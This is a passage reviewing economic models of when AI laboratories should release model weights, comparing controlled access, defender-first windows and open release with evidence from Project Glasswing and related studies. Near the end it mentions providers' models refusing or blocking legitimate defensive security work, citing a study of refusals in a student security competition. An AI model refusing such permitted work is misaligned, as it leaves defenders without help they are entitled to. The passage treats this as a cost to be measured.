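The 2026 model subtracts each year's expected harm H from that year's benefits b, adds up the results over all future years with less weight on later years, and then subtracts a one-time loss I. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The discount rate ρ is 0.35, so a harm one year away counts for about 70 percent as much as the same harm today, and a harm five years away for 17 percent. The one-time loss covers damage caused by a policy's permanence, such as harm from copies of an AI model that nobody can recall.

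### Whom withholding delays

Commey first shows that withholding a model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, adversaries are about four and a half months ahead on average, though a defender may still be first in a given case.

The second result is how much publication adds at a given date. After a year of controlled access, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publication gives the model to both, so it makes a difference to the adversary in the remaining 39 percent of cases and to the defender in the remaining 50 percent. In the baseline, the model is also slightly more useful for attack than for defence, so publication adds 0.43 units of capability to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders.

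The result reverses if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Publication would then add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from publication, because they would otherwise have almost nothing. Commey therefore warns that neither result shows that release is the better policy.

A rival's open-weight release, the most visible source of substitutes, reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey adds up the rates at which separate routes produce substitutes. If comparable open models arrived twice a year in addition to the baseline routes, close to the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, attackers would find substitutes at a rate of 2.95 a year and defenders at 2.70. The average gap between them would shrink from four and a half months to less than two weeks. Withholding would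 still delay defenders more if they could not run the rival's model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a government can supply more easily than a small hospital.

The third result is a threshold. Commey simplifies the model so that harm rises in proportion to capability, and compares controlled access with immediate release. Faster adversaries make release look better, because withholding the model denies them less. Release wins when the adversaries' substitution rate exceeds

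ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ).

θ is how far release would fall short of control if adversaries never found a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries would need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, release is better only if they would need less than nine months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast they are, and if θ is zero or less, release is better however slow they are.

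Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights cannot remove that capability, but it can deprive defenders of a tool. The case for control then depends on opportunistic attackers and on the permanent loss. At the baseline discount rate, the loss of 0.38 that Commey assigns to published weights with safeguards equals a loss of 0.13 a year forever. Publication is better if its other effects bring a net gain of more than 0.13 a year.

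### How much of a head start a window gives

A defender-first window creates a head start if selected defenders have working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the adversaries' substitution rate, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability of a head start is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

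The first part is the chance that a defender would beat an adversary in a race with no deadline, and the second is the chance that one of them finishes before the deadline. Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5 a year, which means that deploying protection takes nearly five months on average, and λ at 0.95 a year. The first part is then 0.72, and the second is 0.12 for a two-week window. Multiplying them gives a probability of a head start of about 9 percent. For the eleven days that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, the probability would be 7 percent.

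The formula probably overstates the benefit of short windows. A constant rate implies that some defenders finish in the first few days, but in practice someone has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it.

Commey could not measure μ, but some evidence has since appeared. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview from about March 2026. Mosk compared the 13 named participants with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from its models. The participants' monthly disclosures of flaws in their own software rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese companies'. When outsiders reported flaws, the participants repaired them at least as quickly as before. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a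 month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, mostly because attackers were already exploiting fewer of them at the time of disclosure.

This is the best available evidence that a defender-first window can improve protection. The size of the effect is less certain, because Anthropic chose the participants and they differ from the Chinese companies in size and in the disclosure rules they follow. Compared with 26 large companies from other countries over a shorter period, the increase was about 40 percent and only weakly significant. Mosk also could not observe when users installed the repairs.

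The same data suggest that defenders are slower than Commey assumed. Before the programme, the participants had repaired within 90 days only 28 percent of the flaws reported through one large disclosure scheme. If repairs occur at a constant rate, the rate is about 1.3 a year, roughly half of Commey's 2.5. The table gives the probability of a head start at each rate, and for adversaries who need only four months on average to find a substitute.

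| Length of window | Baseline | Slower defenders (μ = 1.3) | Faster adversaries (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Three months | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Six months | 60% | 39% | 43% |
| Two years | 72% | 57% | 45% |

In a two-week window, the outcome depends almost entirely on the defenders' speed, because few adversaries find a substitute in that time at either rate. In long windows, the adversaries' speed sets a ceiling that extra time cannot raise. Commey concludes that laboratories should tie the end of a window to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, instead of a date.

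Finding flaws may also have become faster than repairing them. Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all participants, although Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Some of the difference comes from the ordinary delay before disclosure, but Mosk thinks limited capacity to repair flaws may be delaying the disclosure of those that remain.

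### How the four policies rank

At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores slightly higher than immediate release with safeguards. The welfare units in the table have no meaning on their own, so only the differences between policies matter.

To test how much the ranking depends on the chosen values, Commey recalculated it for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over a range for each input. The table also gives the results for a wider set of ranges.

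| Policy | Baseline welfare | Settings where it is best | Same, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey selected, not probabilities, and nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access from 18.3 to 32.3 percent, although only the analyst's choice of what to consider had changed. Nearly a fifth of the defender-first window's wins were by less than 0.01 units, which is practically a tie.

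The shares are less informative than how the best policy changes with the level of misuse. If opportunistic misuse is very low, safeguards have little to prevent and only hinder defenders, so open weights with few restrictions are best. Safeguarded release is best when misuse is moderate, and the defender-first window is best when it is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

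Safeguards matter even though sophisticated users can remove them. Commey assumes they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 percent less productive. With those values, publishing with safeguards is much better than publishing without them. Nobody has measured either percentage for a real model.

In the baseline, immediate release with safeguards scores 0.35 units higher than permanent control. Release gains 0.74 from wider benefits and 0.59 because defenders also have the model, but loses 0.60 to opportunistic misuse and 0.38 because the weights can't be recalled. The gain from wider benefits rests on Commey's assumption that release brings 0.34 units of benefit a year and controlled access 0.08. When Commey scaled that advantage from low to high, the share of settings where controlled access was best fell from 31.5 to 6.5 percent. A reader who expects little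 benefit from open weights would reject the baseline for that reason alone.

### Giving central control a permanent loss too

The baseline subtracts a one-time welfare loss of 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions, and zero for controlled access. Commey thus builds into the starting values the main premise of the asymmetry argument, that release does permanent damage and central control does not.

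Commey acknowledges that control could also cause lasting losses, for example if someone compromised the provider, a government captured it, or many services that depend on it failed together. The 2,048 settings therefore include a loss from control of between 0 and 0.65. The case for holding back weakens as this loss grows. Controlled access is the best policy in 25.8 percent of settings in the quarter of the range with the smallest losses, but in only 12.7 percent in the quarter with the largest. Kolstad studied the same structure for climate policy, with an irreversible loss on each side.

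The baseline ranking is more fragile than those shares suggest. If central control carried a permanent loss of about 0.11, and everything else stayed the same, immediate release with safeguards would be better than a defender-first window of any length. Commey assigns a loss of 0.38, more than three times as large, to publishing the same model. If central control carried that loss too, immediate release would be well ahead.

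For permanent control to rank first instead, the permanent loss from published weights would have to be about 1.17, three times Commey's value. The threshold is this high because a defender-first window already postpones that loss. With these values, fear of irreversible misuse supports a long window much more easily than it supports never publishing.

The model could count concentration twice, because Commey's yearly benefits already include competition and freedom from dependence, and controlled access does worse on both. The one-time loss should cover only what the yearly figures leave out, such as a provider that becomes impossible to dislodge or a seizure of power. Discounting also makes slow entrenchment look small. A harm that begins in five years and lasts forever has about a sixth of the weight of one that begins today, and Commey did not vary the discount rate.

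### Nobody learns anything during the window

In Commey's model, the laboratory sets the publication date at the start and publishes on that date whatever happens. Controlled access is also permanent. The model therefore has no option value, because nothing the laboratory learns can change its decision.

Commey's model assigns no value to testing during the window, which is a serious omission for the asymmetry argument. The window's only advantage in the model is that defenders can prepare. At the baseline, a window shorter than about three and a half months does worse than immediate release, by less than 0.002 units, because the public loses the benefits at once while few defenders have finished their work. A hold of a few weeks therefore has to be justified by testing, as OpenAI's was for gpt-oss.

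Commey lists other simplifications. In the model, a substitute is either adequate or not, though GLM-5.2 was adequate for some tasks and not for others. Adversaries' and defenders' waiting times are independent, which rules out a rival release that reaches both at once. Selected defenders never leak the AI model, although a recipient of LLaMA did leak it. Attackers learn nothing from the defenders' repairs.

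Commey also notes that a laboratory may withhold weights for longer than the planner would, because hosted access earns revenue whether or not the delay protects anyone. It may also publish too soon, to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard.

### Other models of release timing

Commey's window resembles an older practice in software security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models a planner who sets this deadline, knowing that it affects how quickly the vendor works. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a fix but not enough to neglect it.

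*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the release of AI models. In its game, a laboratory first commits to a window. A defender and an attacker then race over a few software flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or derive an exploit from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for every user to install it.

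Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model does little for defence. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. Early access for the defender alone reduced attacks. For Mythos Preview, the best early-access window with two flaws was 24 weeks. Some window was better than both immediate release and permanent withholding in 80 to 95 percent of the random variations they tried for each new model.

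This result supports a window for a reason missing from Commey's formula, which is that equal access can favour attackers because defenders have extra steps to complete. The 168-day estimate is much weaker. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the loss from a week's delay, so they picked a value from the range in which the choice of window was not obvious. They also had another language model, in the role of five security experts, estimate each model's success rates from test results.

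More importantly, the attacker in Landolt and colleagues' model can't get a substitute, so it stays one generation behind until the laboratory publishes. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic judged similarly strong at building attacks, 140 days after Project Glasswing was announced. A 168-day window for Mythos Preview would still have had four weeks left when GLM-5.3 came out. Landolt and colleagues also omit permanent losses on either side and leave competition between laboratories to later work.

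Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model competition between AI developers. Each developer cares about its lead over its strongest rival and chooses whether to open its model. Opening it brings help from outsiders but also helps rivals. If everyone else keeps their models closed, a developer gains by opening its own when outsiders' help is worth more to it than the release is worth to the leader. A developer far behind meets this condition most easily, because the leader has little use for its work.

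The model doesn't include misuse or the date of release, but it is relevant to Commey's substitution rate. Followers can have good reason to publish even if the leader withholds its weights, so a laboratory can't secure a long window just by withholding its own.

### What someone would have to measure

Commey names six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
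- how long defenders need to get one that they can afford and legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether attack or defence is cheaper;
- how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data to themselves.

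Researchers have begun to study some of these. AISI's lag is the closest available estimate of the first, but Commey points out that the gap between two release dates is different from the time an actor needs to obtain and use a substitute. A criminal might steal a model before its release or lack the computers to run it afterwards. Mosk's repair times are relevant to the third, and the study of refusals in a student security competition is relevant to the last. The fourth is probably the hardest, because people who misuse downloaded weights leave no record with the developer.

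Neither permanent loss is on the list, although the baseline ranking depends on both. Commey leaves the model's users to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. There is also more historical evidence for one loss than for the other. Courts have a century of cases on how long monopolies last, which at least limits the plausible values for ordinary market power, but there are no cases of a published model causing a catastrophe or of a government using exclusive AI to make itself permanent.
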